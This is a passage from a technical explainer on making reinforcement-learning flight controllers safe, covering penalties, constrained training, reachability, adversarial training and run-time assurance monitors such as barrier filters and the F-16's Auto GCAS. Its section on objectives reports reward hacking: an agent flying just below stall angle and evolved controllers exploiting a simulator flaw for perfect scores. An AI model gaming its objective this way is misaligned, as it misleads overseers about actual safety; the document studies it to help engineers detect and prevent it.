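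A larger penalty is easy to write into the reward, but the agent will almost never encounter it. Suppose a turn breaks the floor once in a million attempts, which is a thousand times too often. With $C$ at a billion, the turn is worth about −999 points on average. But the agent learns from batches of experience, and no batch gives an estimate near that value. If each batch contains a thousand turns, nothing goes wrong in about 999 of every thousand batches, and the turn appears to be worth +1. In the remaining batch, it appears to be worth about −1,000,000.

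If each turn has a probability $p$ of incurring the penalty, estimating the average penalty to within about 10% takes roughly $100/p$ turns. When $p$ is one in a billion, that is 100 billion turns, which would take about three years in a simulator that completes a thousand turns a second. The policy would also have to stay the same throughout, but training constantly changes it.

When a breach does occur, the single penalty can undo what the agent learned from a huge number of good turns, because the corrections to the network's weights generally grow with the penalty. The critic also has to predict values from minus a billion to 1. Networks usually train with numbers that keep about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds a billion plus one to a billion and the point for the tighter turn disappears. Dividing every reward by a billion doesn't help, because the tighter turn is then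 worth only a billionth of a point.

PHANG-MAN's penalty starts above the 1,000-foot floor, so the agent can learn from it on many flights without breaking the limit. This helps a great deal in practice, but the penalty is no longer tied to the probability of a breach. Nobody can work out from its slope at 1,300 feet whether the agent will drop below 1,000 feet once in a thousand hours or once in a billion.

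### Letting training set the penalty

Engineers can also specify how much unsafe behaviour they will tolerate and let the training algorithm find the penalty. They describe the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*, which separates the reward $r$ from a cost $c$ that measures unsafe behaviour:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

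Here $\pi$ is the policy and $d$ is the budget for unsafe behaviour. The usual way to solve this is with a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, a penalty weight that changes during training. The agent maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, and after each round the algorithm updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

$J_c$ is the cost the agent has just incurred, and $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. $\lambda$ rises while the cost is over the limit, which increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour, and falls once the cost is under the limit. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) trains a drone this way, with a cost based on the distance to the nearest obstacle and a second critic that predicts future cost.

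This saves engineers from guessing $C$, but it doesn't make rare events easier to learn from. With a budget of one breach in a billion turns, $\lambda$ would have to climb to about a billion before the agent gave up turns that were slightly too risky. Training would then have the same difficulties as with a fixed penalty of that size.

The multiplier also rises only after the agent has broken the limit. It often overshoots, making the agent too cautious, then falls and lets the breaches return. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute both the oscillations and frequent safety violations to a built-in lag and to sensitivity to the method's settings. They use a technique from control engineering to steady the multiplier and report up to 74% fewer violations, in tests that did not involve aircraft.

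A more basic problem is that the budget limits only an average. An agent can meet a budget of one breach per hundred flights by staying safe from 99 starting positions and going below the floor every time from the hundredth. Costs are also summed over time, so a short, deep breach can count for less than a long, shallow one. In the fixed-wing experiment from *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025), every state outside the limits has a cost of 1, however far outside them the aircraft is.

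Researchers have tried to make the constraint more local. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, describes a method called Feasible Actor Critic, which replaces the single multiplier with one that depends on the state, $\lambda(s)$. The price of unsafe behaviour can then be high close to an obstacle and low elsewhere. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) points out that a brief violation near an obstacle may simply be a collision, and replaces the average over a flight with a measure that leans towards the worst step. A standard measure of this kind is the log-mean-exponential:

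$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{\beta c_t}\Big)$$

If a flight has 100 steps, with a cost of 1 on one step and 0 on all the others, the ordinary average is 0.01. With $\beta = 20$, the formula gives 0.77, so a single bad step has a much larger effect on the result. The constraint usually still applies to the average over flights, so good flights can still offset a bad one.

### Weighting the worst flights

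*Conditional value at risk* deals with bad flights directly. If $Z$ is the total cost of a flight, it is the average of $Z$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of flights:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, Z-\nu)\big]\Big\}$$

The value of $\nu$ that solves this is the threshold where the worst flights begin, and the formula adds the average amount by which those flights exceed it.

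If $\alpha$ is 1% in the turning example, only the worst hundredth of outcomes counts. If breaches are rarer than 1%, they all fall within that hundredth and make up $p/\alpha$ of it. The agent therefore accepts the tighter turn only if $p < \alpha/C$. With $C$ still at 1,000, the acceptable risk drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the critic doesn't have to predict larger numbers.

The drawback is that the agent learns from only one flight in a hundred. To reach one in a billion with the same $C$, $\alpha$ would have to be one in a million, and the agent would need a million flights for each example it learns from. Weighting the worst flights makes an agent more cautious only about dangers that occur in its training flights.

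### Learning which states can still be saved

An aircraft can be above the altitude floor and already certain to go through it. Suppose it is 800 feet above the floor in a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, and can pull at most 5 g. It needs about 1,000 feet to level out, so even a perfect recovery will take it about 200 feet below the floor. A penalty for crossing the floor is applied only when the aircraft crosses it, although the mistake happened earlier.

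*Reachability* methods train a network to predict this. Let $b(x)$ measure how far state $x$ is beyond a limit, with negative values for states inside it. The value of a state is the worst breach that will follow if the agent flies as well as possible from then on:

$$V(x_k) = \min_{u}\, \max\big\{\,b(x_k),\; V(x_{k+1})\,\big\}$$

where $u$ is the command and $x_{k+1}$ is the state it leads to. In the dive, $b$ is −800 feet but $V$ is about +200. The states where $V$ is zero or less form the safe set. Because the formula takes a maximum instead of a sum, long stretches of good flying can't offset a breach, and nobody has to choose a penalty.

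Avoiding every breach is not enough, because the aircraft also has a task to do. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two aims at MIT. They gave the agent a budget $z$ for the cost of the task, such as time spent away from its target altitude, and trained it to minimise

$$\max\Big\{\,\max_{k\ge 0}\, b(x_k),\;\; \sum_{k\ge 0} l(x_k) - z\,\Big\}$$

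where $l$ is the task cost at each step. With a large budget, the breach term is the larger of the two, and the agent concentrates on safety. With a small budget, it concentrates on the task. So and Fan trained one agent over a whole range of budgets. Then, for each of many starting states, they searched for the smallest budget at which the agent's own predictions showed no breach, and trained another network to supply that budget from the starting state. Since the budget is subtracted instead of multiplied, it doesn't inflate the corrections to the network as a large $\lambda$ does.

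The method was tested on a simulated F-16 with 17 state variables and four controls. The aircraft had to settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground while staying inside a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high. A run counted as safe if the aircraft never broke a limit, and as stabilised if it reached the target band and stayed there for the last 50 steps.

| Training method | Safe runs | Stabilised runs |
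|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Penalty weight 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| So and Fan, large fixed budget | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| So and Fan, learned budget | 82.3% | 84.3% |

Increasing the penalty from 1 to 10 made the aircraft less safe and nearly stopped it from doing its task. Researchers So and Fan suspect that large costs destabilised training. A penalty of 10 had worked perfectly on their simplest test, a point moving along a line, so success on a small problem is weak evidence that a penalty will suit an aircraft.

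The Lagrangian agent usually stayed in the corridor but almost never settled at the target. Because So and Fan had set its budget for breaches at zero, the multiplier could only rise. Where no command could prevent a breach, it kept rising until it hit its maximum or training broke down.

The new method matched the Lagrangian agent for safety and stabilised about seventy times as many runs. Zewe (2023) writes in *A step toward safe and reliable autopilots for flying* (MIT News) that it was the only method tested that stabilised all trajectories while maintaining safety. That claim doesn't fit the F-16 results, in which nearly 18% of runs broke a limit. But the runs began from random states, some of which were probably impossible to recover from. Nobody knows how many, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the 82% safety rate. Zewe describes hardware trials as future work,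 and So and Fan note that their method doesn't allow for errors in the aircraft model.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to fly a quadrotor along a vertical loop that passes through a ceiling three metres up, with walls a metre away on either side. In all ten training runs, the quadrotor stayed within all three limits in every sampled episode. The agent also has a separately trained backup policy, so the experiment doesn't show what the training objective could achieve alone.

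### Smooth commands and evolved agents

None of these constraints stops an agent from jerking the controls while it stays within its limits. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion found that very fast oscillations had little effect on the other terms of their reward, so they added one that discouraged large changes in elevator and thrust from one step to the next. A more general version adds two terms to the loss that the policy $\mu$ minimises:

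$$w_S\,\lVert \mu(s)-\mu(\tilde s)\rVert_2 \;+\; w_T\,\lVert \mu(s_t)-\mu(s_{t+1})\rVert_2$$

The first term penalises different commands in nearly identical states $s$ and $\tilde s$, and the second penalises different commands in consecutive states. The weights $w_S$ and $w_T$ set how much smoothness matters compared with performance.

Gavra and van Kampen, at TU Delft, examined why agents give jittery commands. A neural network can easily produce rapid changes, and the most common training methods add random noise to commands so that the agent explores. The simulated Citation also smooths out the jitter before it affects the flight path, so jitter barely reduces the agent's reward. In their comparison of smoothness methods, the conventionally trained agent had the highest return and by far the most jittery commands, scoring about −1,500 on a scale where zero is perfectly smooth.

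An alternative method trains a population of up to fifty policies alongside one trained conventionally. In each generation, every policy flies several times. The method keeps the best policies, trains offspring from pairs of them to imitate whichever parent has the better command in each situation, and copies other policies with small random changes to their weights. From time to time, the conventional policy replaces the weakest member. The method explores by changing weights instead of adding noise to commands, and the population of fifty scored about −5 for smoothness without a smoothness term in the objective.

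The method is "safety-informed" because of the way it changes the weights. It keeps a record of moments when the aircraft entered a dangerous state, which Gavra and van Kampen define as an angle of attack of at least 11 degrees or a bank of at least 60 degrees. For each weight in the network, it then calculates how sensitive the commands at those moments are to a small change in that weight. If $s$ is this sensitivity, the offspring's weights $\theta_o$ come from a normal distribution around the parent's weights $\theta_p$:

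$$\theta_o \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\theta_p,\; \frac{\sigma}{s}\,I\Big)$$

The more a weight affects behaviour in dangerous states, the less training changes it. Gavra and van Kampen state that this discourages unsafe exploration but does not guarantee safety.

The agents trained at one altitude and speed with no faults, and were then tested in ten conditions. With the ailerons limited to one degree of movement, the evolved agent's tracking error was 45% lower than the conventional agent's, which kept commanding movement that the damaged ailerons couldn't provide. With the rudder jammed at 15 degrees, the conventional agent did about 6% better. In thin air at 10,000 metres, the evolved agent's error grew by 60% and the conventional agent's by 31%.

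All of these results come from simulation, and most measure how accurately the aircraft followed commands. After training, neither kind of agent ended its training flights early, so those flights can't show which is less likely to crash. The special rule for changing weights led to higher rewards than simpler rules, but a higher reward is only indirect evidence of safety.

### Training against faults and an adversary

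Many groups go further and include faults in training. They vary the aircraft's weight, the weather or the sensor errors between flights so that the agent can't depend on one set of conditions. An adversary can search for the most damaging variations. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies this approach to errors in the aircraft model.

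Koopman and Zammit-Mangion trained a second agent, the "Gremlin", to make their A320 agent stall. The Gremlin could shift the angle-of-attack reading by up to 10 degrees in either direction and earned a reward whenever the aircraft stalled. They then put the A320 agent into stalls at four altitudes and compared it with a version trained without the Gremlin.

| Training | Sensor during the test | Time to bring the angle of attack below 15° | Returned to target altitude | Returned to target speed |
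|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Gremlin | Working | 0.5 s | 32% | 100% |
| Without Gremlin | Reading drifts down | 35 s | 16% | 0% |
| With Gremlin | Working | 10 s | 82% | 90% |
| With Gremlin | Reading drifts down | 10 s | 77% | 93% |

After training with the Gremlin, the faulty sensor barely affected the agent. But when the sensor was working, the agent took about ten seconds to reduce the angle of attack, up from about half a second without the Gremlin. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion emphasise that performance stayed constant, but spending that much longer in a stall is much worse. The agent may have learned to rely less on a sensor that is usually right.

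The tests with faulty sensors used the same kind of fault as the training. Moving the centre of gravity by 50 inches was a fairer test of how the agent handled the unexpected, because it had never encountered that change. The agent always regained its target speed at 20,000 feet, but did so in only 47% of runs at 32,000 feet. Adversarial training protects against the disturbances the adversary can produce, and engineers still have to choose which ones to include.

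### Objectives that miss the point

Even a perfect training algorithm would produce only the behavior that the engineers' written objective rewards. In *reward hacking*, an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective. Heron's near-collisions in the AlphaDogfight Trials were close to reward hacking.

Koopman and Zammit-Mangion expected their flight-control agent to avoid stalls without much incentive, because a stalled aircraft can't hold its altitude or speed and so earns less reward. In early experiments, the agent instead learned to fly just below the critical angle of attack, where the simulated aircraft still flew well enough to earn reward. A pilot would regard this as dangerous, since a gust could stall the wing, but the reward didn't account for the lost safety margin. They then added a small reward for keeping the angle of attack well below the limit.

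A constraint would not necessarily have prevented this. If engineers had forbidden the agent to exceed the critical angle, it could still have flown at the same angle without breaking the constraint. They would have had to foresee the need for a margin below the critical angle and require one.

Even a correct objective can reward the wrong behaviour if the simulator has a flaw. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt in 1997 to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aim was to stop the aircraft with as little force as possible. Some controllers applied a force too large for the simulator to represent, so it recorded the force as zero and gave them a perfect score.

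Most simulator errors are less obvious. If the model gives the aircraft slightly too much lift in a steep turn, every method above will train an agent that uses the extra lift. Its value function will mark as safe some states from which the real aircraft cannot recover, and its average cost will be within budget in the simulator but may exceed it in the air. Varying the model during training helps only if the variations cover how the real aircraft behaves.

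Dharna and colleagues conclude that most reward functions have exploitable loopholes and advise developers not to trust a new objective even after extensive experiments. An engineer who finds a loophole can usually close it, often with one extra term, as in the A320 case. But an agent that exploits a loophole scores well, so someone has to find the loophole by watching how the aircraft flies.

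## How is safety added around an agent after training?

Nobody can be certain that training has taught an agent every limit, so engineers can also put a run-time assurance system between the agent and the controls. Unlike the agent's neural network, this system can be simple enough to verify by aviation's ordinary methods.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The idea goes back to the *Simplex architecture*, which software researchers designed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade a control system while it was running. The new controller, which may contain mistakes, operates the machine. A simpler, trusted controller takes over if the new one drives the machine towards a dangerous state. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) traces the approach to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and a 2001 article by Sha, who proposed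 it for aerospace.

ASTM, an international standards organisation, turned the approach into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM still listed as active in 2026. It is mainly for drones, though parts of it may apply to crewed aircraft. A "complex function" is anything that its makers did not develop under accepted aviation practices such as DO-178C, so a learned agent qualifies. The system repeats these steps throughout the flight:

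1. An input manager checks the sensor data. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares independent measurements with each other.
2. The agent proposes a command.
3. A safety monitor checks the command, the aircraft's motion or both against a trigger threshold.
4. If the threshold is crossed, the monitor selects a backup controller, and a switch sends that controller's command to the aircraft.
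5. When the agent's behaviour is acceptable again, the monitor may give control back.

The trigger threshold lies some way inside the real limit, which leaves the backup controller a margin in which to act. The backup may return the aircraft to normal flight or only hold it within that margin. The safeguard has failed if the aircraft crosses the real limit.

The safeguard works only in states where a monitor can detect the danger and a backup can also deal with it. ASTM writes this as

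$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

where $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of states that backup controller $i$ can handle and $D_{M_j}$ is the set in which monitor $j$ can detect misbehaviour. Suppose a monitor detects stalls at any height, but the backup needs 5,000 feet to recover from one. The system then covers stalls only above 5,000 feet, and the standard forbids designers to rely on it lower down.

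Everything except the agent must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets. If a bad command could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and backup need the most rigorous development, but they are small programs with traceable requirements. Developers can then retrain the agent with little change to the approval, as the 2021 edition explicitly allows.

### Switching, filtering and latching

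Safeguards differ in how they handle an unsafe command and how soon they return control to the agent. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three designs.

| Design | What happens to an unsafe command | When the agent regains control |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | A pre-planned safety manoeuvre replaces it | Once the danger has passed |
| Filtering | The filter changes it slightly to keep within the limits | The agent keeps control, within the limits |
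| Latched | The backup controller replaces it for a longer period | Once the aircraft meets a set condition |

With switching, engineers may need to verify only one or two manoeuvres. But switching can cause *chattering*, in which the backup raises the nose, the monitor returns control to the agent, the agent dives again and the cycle repeats. ASTM advises designers to prevent chattering and requires them to avoid harmful jolts during transfers of control. Latching stops the chattering but delays the agent's return to control. Lazarus and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the backup stops a drone's rotors and opens a parachute, so the agent never regains control.

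A filter intervenes more smoothly, which matters to a pilot on board, and the Have Leash designers chose one for avoiding collisions and keeping the aircraft inside the test area. But a filter requires more knowledge of the aircraft, because it has to calculate what each possible command would do.

### The control barrier filter

The filter Hobbs and colleagues describe uses a control barrier function. Let $x$ be the aircraft's state and $u$ the command, and suppose the state changes according to

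$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where $f$ describes how the aircraft would move with the command at zero and $g$ describes the effect of the command. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The aircraft stays inside if $h$ never falls when it is at zero:

$$\dot{h} \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad h = 0$$

A filter that enforced this only at the edge would do nothing until the aircraft got there and then demand a sudden correction. The usual condition therefore limits how fast $h$ may fall everywhere in the safe set:

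$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -k\,h(x), \qquad k>0$$

Far from the edge, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge, it may fall only slowly. If $h$ falls as fast as the condition allows, then $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-kt}$, which approaches zero without reaching it. A larger $k$ makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. (The general form replaces $kh$ with any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero.)

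By the chain rule, $\dot{h} = \nabla h(x)\cdot[f(x)+g(x)u]$, so the condition is linear in the command. The filter looks for the allowed command closest to the agent's:

$$u_{safe} = \arg\min_{u\in U}\ \lVert u-u_{agent}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big[f(x)+g(x)u\big] + k\,h(x) \ge 0$$

$U$ is the set of commands the aircraft can carry out. If the agent's command already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged. Each additional limit adds another condition with its own $h$. With simple bounds on the commands, the problem is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers can solve quickly enough to repeat throughout a flight.

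### Why an altitude floor needs more than altitude

Choosing $h$ is the hard part. For example, suppose an aircraft is at height $z$ above an altitude floor, with vertical speed $w$ (negative when descending). The command $u$ is its vertical acceleration, which can be up to 40 m/s² in either direction.

The obvious choice is $h = z$, which is positive above the floor and zero on it. But then $\dot{h} = w$, which doesn't contain $u$. No command can instantly change how fast the aircraft is descending, so the filter has nothing to adjust. A switch that waits until the aircraft reaches the floor is no better. At a descent rate of 100 m/s, the aircraft needs 2.5 seconds to stop descending, and in that time it loses

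$$\frac{100^2}{2\times 40} = 125 \text{ m}$$

The aircraft ends up 125 metres below the floor, even though the backup responded perfectly. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same problem in formation flight, where a wingman may still be at the minimum distance from the lead but closing too fast to avoid a collision.

The barrier therefore has to include the stopping distance. While the aircraft is descending, engineers can use

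$$h = z - \frac{w^2}{2\times 40}$$

Its rate of change is $\dot{h} = w(1-u/40)$, which does depend on the command, and the barrier condition becomes

$$u \ge 40\left(1-\frac{k\,h}{|w|}\right)$$

Suppose the aircraft is descending at 100 m/s, $k$ is 1 per second, and the agent commands −10 m/s² to steepen the dive.

| Height above floor | $h$ | Lowest acceleration allowed | Command after the filter |
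|---|---|---|---|
| 325 m | 200 m | −40 m/s² | −10 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 225 m | 100 m | 0 | 0 |
| 175 m | 50 m | 20 m/s² | 20 m/s² |
| 125 m | 0 | 40 m/s² | 40 m/s² |

The filter never requires an acceleration above 40 m/s² while $h$ is zero or more, so the aircraft can always comply. The pilot's tolerance also limits the available acceleration. An upward acceleration of 40 m/s² feels like about 5 g, because gravity adds to it. If the pilot could bear only 3 g, the available acceleration would be about 20 m/s² and the stopping distance would double to 250 metres.

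For a real aircraft, engineers often can't write down the stopping distance so neatly. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, use a more general method, the *high-order* barrier function, which differentiates the limit repeatedly until the command appears. For the altitude floor, this means starting from $h=z$ and applying the rate condition twice:

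$$u + 2k\,w + k^2 z \ge 0$$

With $k$ at 0.4, an aircraft descending at 100 m/s must pull its full 40 m/s² at 250 metres, twice the height it needs to level off. At 150 m/s, on the edge of the safe set, the formula requires 60 m/s², which the aircraft can't deliver. Engineers therefore still have to check that the aircraft can meet the condition the method gives the filter.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

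The US Air Force already relies on a run-time safeguard of this general kind, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example and treats the pilot as the untrusted function, because even licensed pilots can become disoriented or pass out.

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority, according to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*:

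- **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
- **Do not interfere.** It must allow low flying, ground attack, air combat and close formation, and act only when it has to.
- **Prevent collisions.** It must manoeuvre the aircraft automatically to keep it from hitting the ground.

Preventing collisions ranks last among Auto GCAS's requirements, although it is the system's purpose. A system that put it first would pull up early whenever there was doubt, and pilots on low-level missions would have good reason to switch it off. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares the path with a stored terrain map. It waits until a crash is likely, then warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a 5 g climb and returns control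 once the aircraft is on a safe path.

In one case that Shapiro describes, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system had made 12 saves, in which 13 pilots survived, by November 2024, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes. The laboratory also reports that the system moved to the F-35 in 2019. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version in April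 2026, according to Teichmann's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

These saves are evidence that an automatic system can take control from a pilot and return it safely. They don't give a failure rate, because a count of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary recoveries. The test flights allow an estimate, since the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and representative, they would show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 recoveries. That is very useful for a pilot who would otherwise hit the ground, but much less reassuring for an agent that needs rescuing every day.

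An agent may need rescuing far more often than a human pilot, who seldom flies at the ground by mistake. Heron's agent deliberately risked collisions as a tactic. The order of the requirements may also suit a human better than an agent. Designers might reasonably put preventing collisions above not interfering when nobody fully trusts the agent and a pilot is on board.

### Errors in the model and the sensors

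A barrier filter's guarantee depends on its equations matching the aircraft. In the altitude example, suppose a switch starts the 40 m/s² pull-up at the last possible moment, 125 metres above the floor. Small errors then have substantial effects:

- If the aircraft can only manage 35 m/s², perhaps because it is carrying more weight, it needs 143 metres and ends up 18 metres below the floor.
- If the sensors show a descent rate of 90 m/s when it is really 100, the switch waits until 101 metres and the aircraft ends up 24 metres below the floor.
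- If half a second passes between the decision and the full pull-up, the aircraft loses another 50 metres.

With all three errors at once, the aircraft ends up about 92 metres below the floor. ASTM requires designers to measure every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery and advises them to add safety margins. McQuinn and colleagues include a fixed buffer in their barrier condition for the same reason. But a margin large enough to cover all three errors would start the pull-up at about 217 metres and rule out a lot of safe low flying.

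A margin does not help if the sensor reading is badly wrong. If the agent and the safeguard use the same altimeter, one fault can give both the wrong altitude. The input manager's cross-checks can catch a reading that disagrees with other instruments or changes in a physically impossible way, but they cannot catch a plausible error that all the instruments share.

### When limits conflict

Suppose the aircraft is near the floor and another aircraft is just above it. The floor's barrier condition requires an upward acceleration of at least 20 m/s², and the separation condition allows at most 10 m/s². No command meets both conditions, so the optimisation has no solution and the filter has no command to send.

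McQuinn and colleagues had this problem with a simulated satellite that had to point its antenna at a ground station, keep its solar panel in sunlight and avoid overheating, among other limits. They added a *slack variable* $\delta_i$ for each limit that the filter may break:

$$u_{safe} = \arg\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \lVert u-u_{agent}\rVert^2 + \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad BC_i(x,u) \ge \delta_i$$

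$BC_i$ is the left-hand side of the barrier condition for limit $i$. A negative $\delta_i$ lets the filter break that condition, but the weight $p_i$ is so large (for example, $10^{12}$) that the filter does this only when it can't find a command that meets every condition. At least one limit must have no slack variable.

Engineers therefore have to decide before the flight which limit to relax first. For the aircraft between the altitude floor and the traffic, they would probably choose the separation limit, because a slightly smaller gap usually harms nobody, while flying below the floor risks hitting the ground. That ranking may be wrong if the other aircraft is 50 feet away, and fixed weights reflect this difference only crudely.

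### Learning when to switch

A safeguard must take over early enough to keep the aircraft safe, but not so often that the agent becomes useless. ASTM requires a threshold that keeps the aircraft within its limits and recommends an acceptable rate of false alarms, but it does not specify how to find such a threshold. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problems with the two common rules.

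One rule predicts where the aircraft will go under the agent's control and switches to a backup controller if the predicted path breaks a limit. Suppose the prediction covers one second, and the aircraft is 200 metres above the altitude floor, descending at 100 m/s. In one second it will still be 100 metres above the floor, so the agent keeps control. But the aircraft needs 125 metres to stop descending, so by then no backup can keep it above the floor. A longer prediction helps in this example, but Miller and colleagues show that for any fixed prediction time, there can be a system that can no longer be saved when the danger first appears in the prediction.

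The other rule switches to the backup as soon as the aircraft is about to leave the states from which the backup can recover. This is always safe if engineers calculate those states correctly, but it can be too cautious. For example, if the backup pulls only 3 g and the agent can pull 5 g, the backup has to take over at 250 metres, even when the agent was about to level out safely.

Miller and colleagues trained a network to choose between the two controllers. It earned a point for every step on which the untrusted controller flew, and paid a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. For a system without randomness, they proved that the best possible switching rule is also safe, as long as some safe rule exists and the penalty is

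$$p = -\frac{r_{max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $r_{max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $n$ is the number of possible system states. A finite penalty is enough because the system is deterministic, so a rule either leads to a breach or it doesn't. In a system with randomness, the penalty must also be divided by the probability of the least likely path, which makes it enormous again, like the penalties for one-in-a-billion risks.

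An aircraft simulator has far too many states to use this formula directly, so Miller and colleagues replaced $n$ with the length of a training flight. With 400 steps and $\gamma$ at 0.995, the penalty comes to about 1,500 points. They then used 100 randomised runs of each scenario to compare the trained switch with one that calculates every position the aircraft could reach. In the table, "share" is the proportion of time the untrusted controller flew.

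| Simulated scenario | Share with trained switch | Share with calculated switch |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft following a leader among ground obstacles and buildings | 89% | 48% |
| Simplified vehicle following a leader past an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Four aircraft in formation with a leader | 47% | 54% |

Neither switch allowed a safety violation in these runs. The trained switch clearly helped in the most realistic single-aircraft scenario, but it was more cautious than the calculated one in the other two. A hundred runs without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 3%. The untrusted controller in the single-aircraft scenario was a conventional control formula, so the results don't show how well the switch would handle a trained agent.

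The proof applies to the best possible switching rule, and training may not find it. The switch for the single aircraft was a network with about 645,000 adjustable numbers, so the monitor would be as hard to verify as the agent. That defeats much of the purpose of run-time assurance and would make it hard to meet ASTM's requirement that the monitor itself be assured.

Lazarus and colleagues accepted a less capable rule to avoid this. Their simulated six-rotor drone used the parachute as its backup. They trained the switch as a weighted sum of nine quantities: the drone's distance from the edge of its permitted airspace in three directions, its speed in three directions, the wind in two, and whether the parachute was already open. Engineers can read the weights and see, for example, whether flying fast towards the boundary makes the switch more likely to deploy the parachute.

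Training penalized the switch 1 point for letting the drone leave its airspace and $\alpha$ points for opening the parachute. The switch should therefore open the parachute roughly when the chance of leaving exceeds $\alpha$, so designers can set how much risk to accept by choosing $\alpha$. In gusts that blew the unprotected drone out of its airspace on about a quarter of flights, the learned switch gave a better trade-off between safety and needless deployments than a rule that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary.

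The switch was hard to train because reinforcement learning tries actions at random, and opening the parachute ends the mission. If the switch opened it at random on 1% of steps, fewer than one flight in 20,000 would last 1,000 steps. At first, the switch opened the parachute on every flight. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting its training with flights controlled by the fixed-distance rule.

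### Learning the barrier itself

Other researchers keep the barrier filter but learn $h$ from data. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that writing a barrier function by hand often takes considerable expertise in the system. An enemy missile that steers towards the aircraft has no simple stopping distance like the one for the altitude floor.

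Scukins and Ögren (2021), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Create Control Barrier Functions for Explicit Risk Mitigation in Adversarial Environments*, used simulations to learn a function for the missile case. It predicts the smallest future distance between the aircraft and the missile if the pilot evades as well as possible. If $V(x)$ is that distance and $d$ is the smallest distance the pilot will accept, a barrier follows directly:

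$$h(x) = V(x) - d$$

The pilot can change $d$ during the mission, and the system restricts the pilot's choices to those that keep the predicted distance from the missile above $d$. Lowering $d$ gives the pilot more freedom to attack but increases the risk by allowing the aircraft closer to the missile. This handles risk better than a weight hidden in a reward, because the pilot sets $d$ in units that are meaningful in the cockpit.

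The function closely resembles the reachability value that So and Fan trained for their F-16, which predicts the worst future breach. They used that value to train the agent, whereas Scukins and Ögren use their function to limit commands. Both guarantees hold only if the learned values are right. If the network overestimates how far away the missile will pass, the filter will allow commands it should block. A real missile may also behave differently from the simulated one.

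### Dangers nobody specified

A safeguard protects only against the dangers its designers built it to handle. The Have Leash filter doesn't account for jet wash, and Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with stored terrain, so it can't avoid a new mast that isn't on the map.

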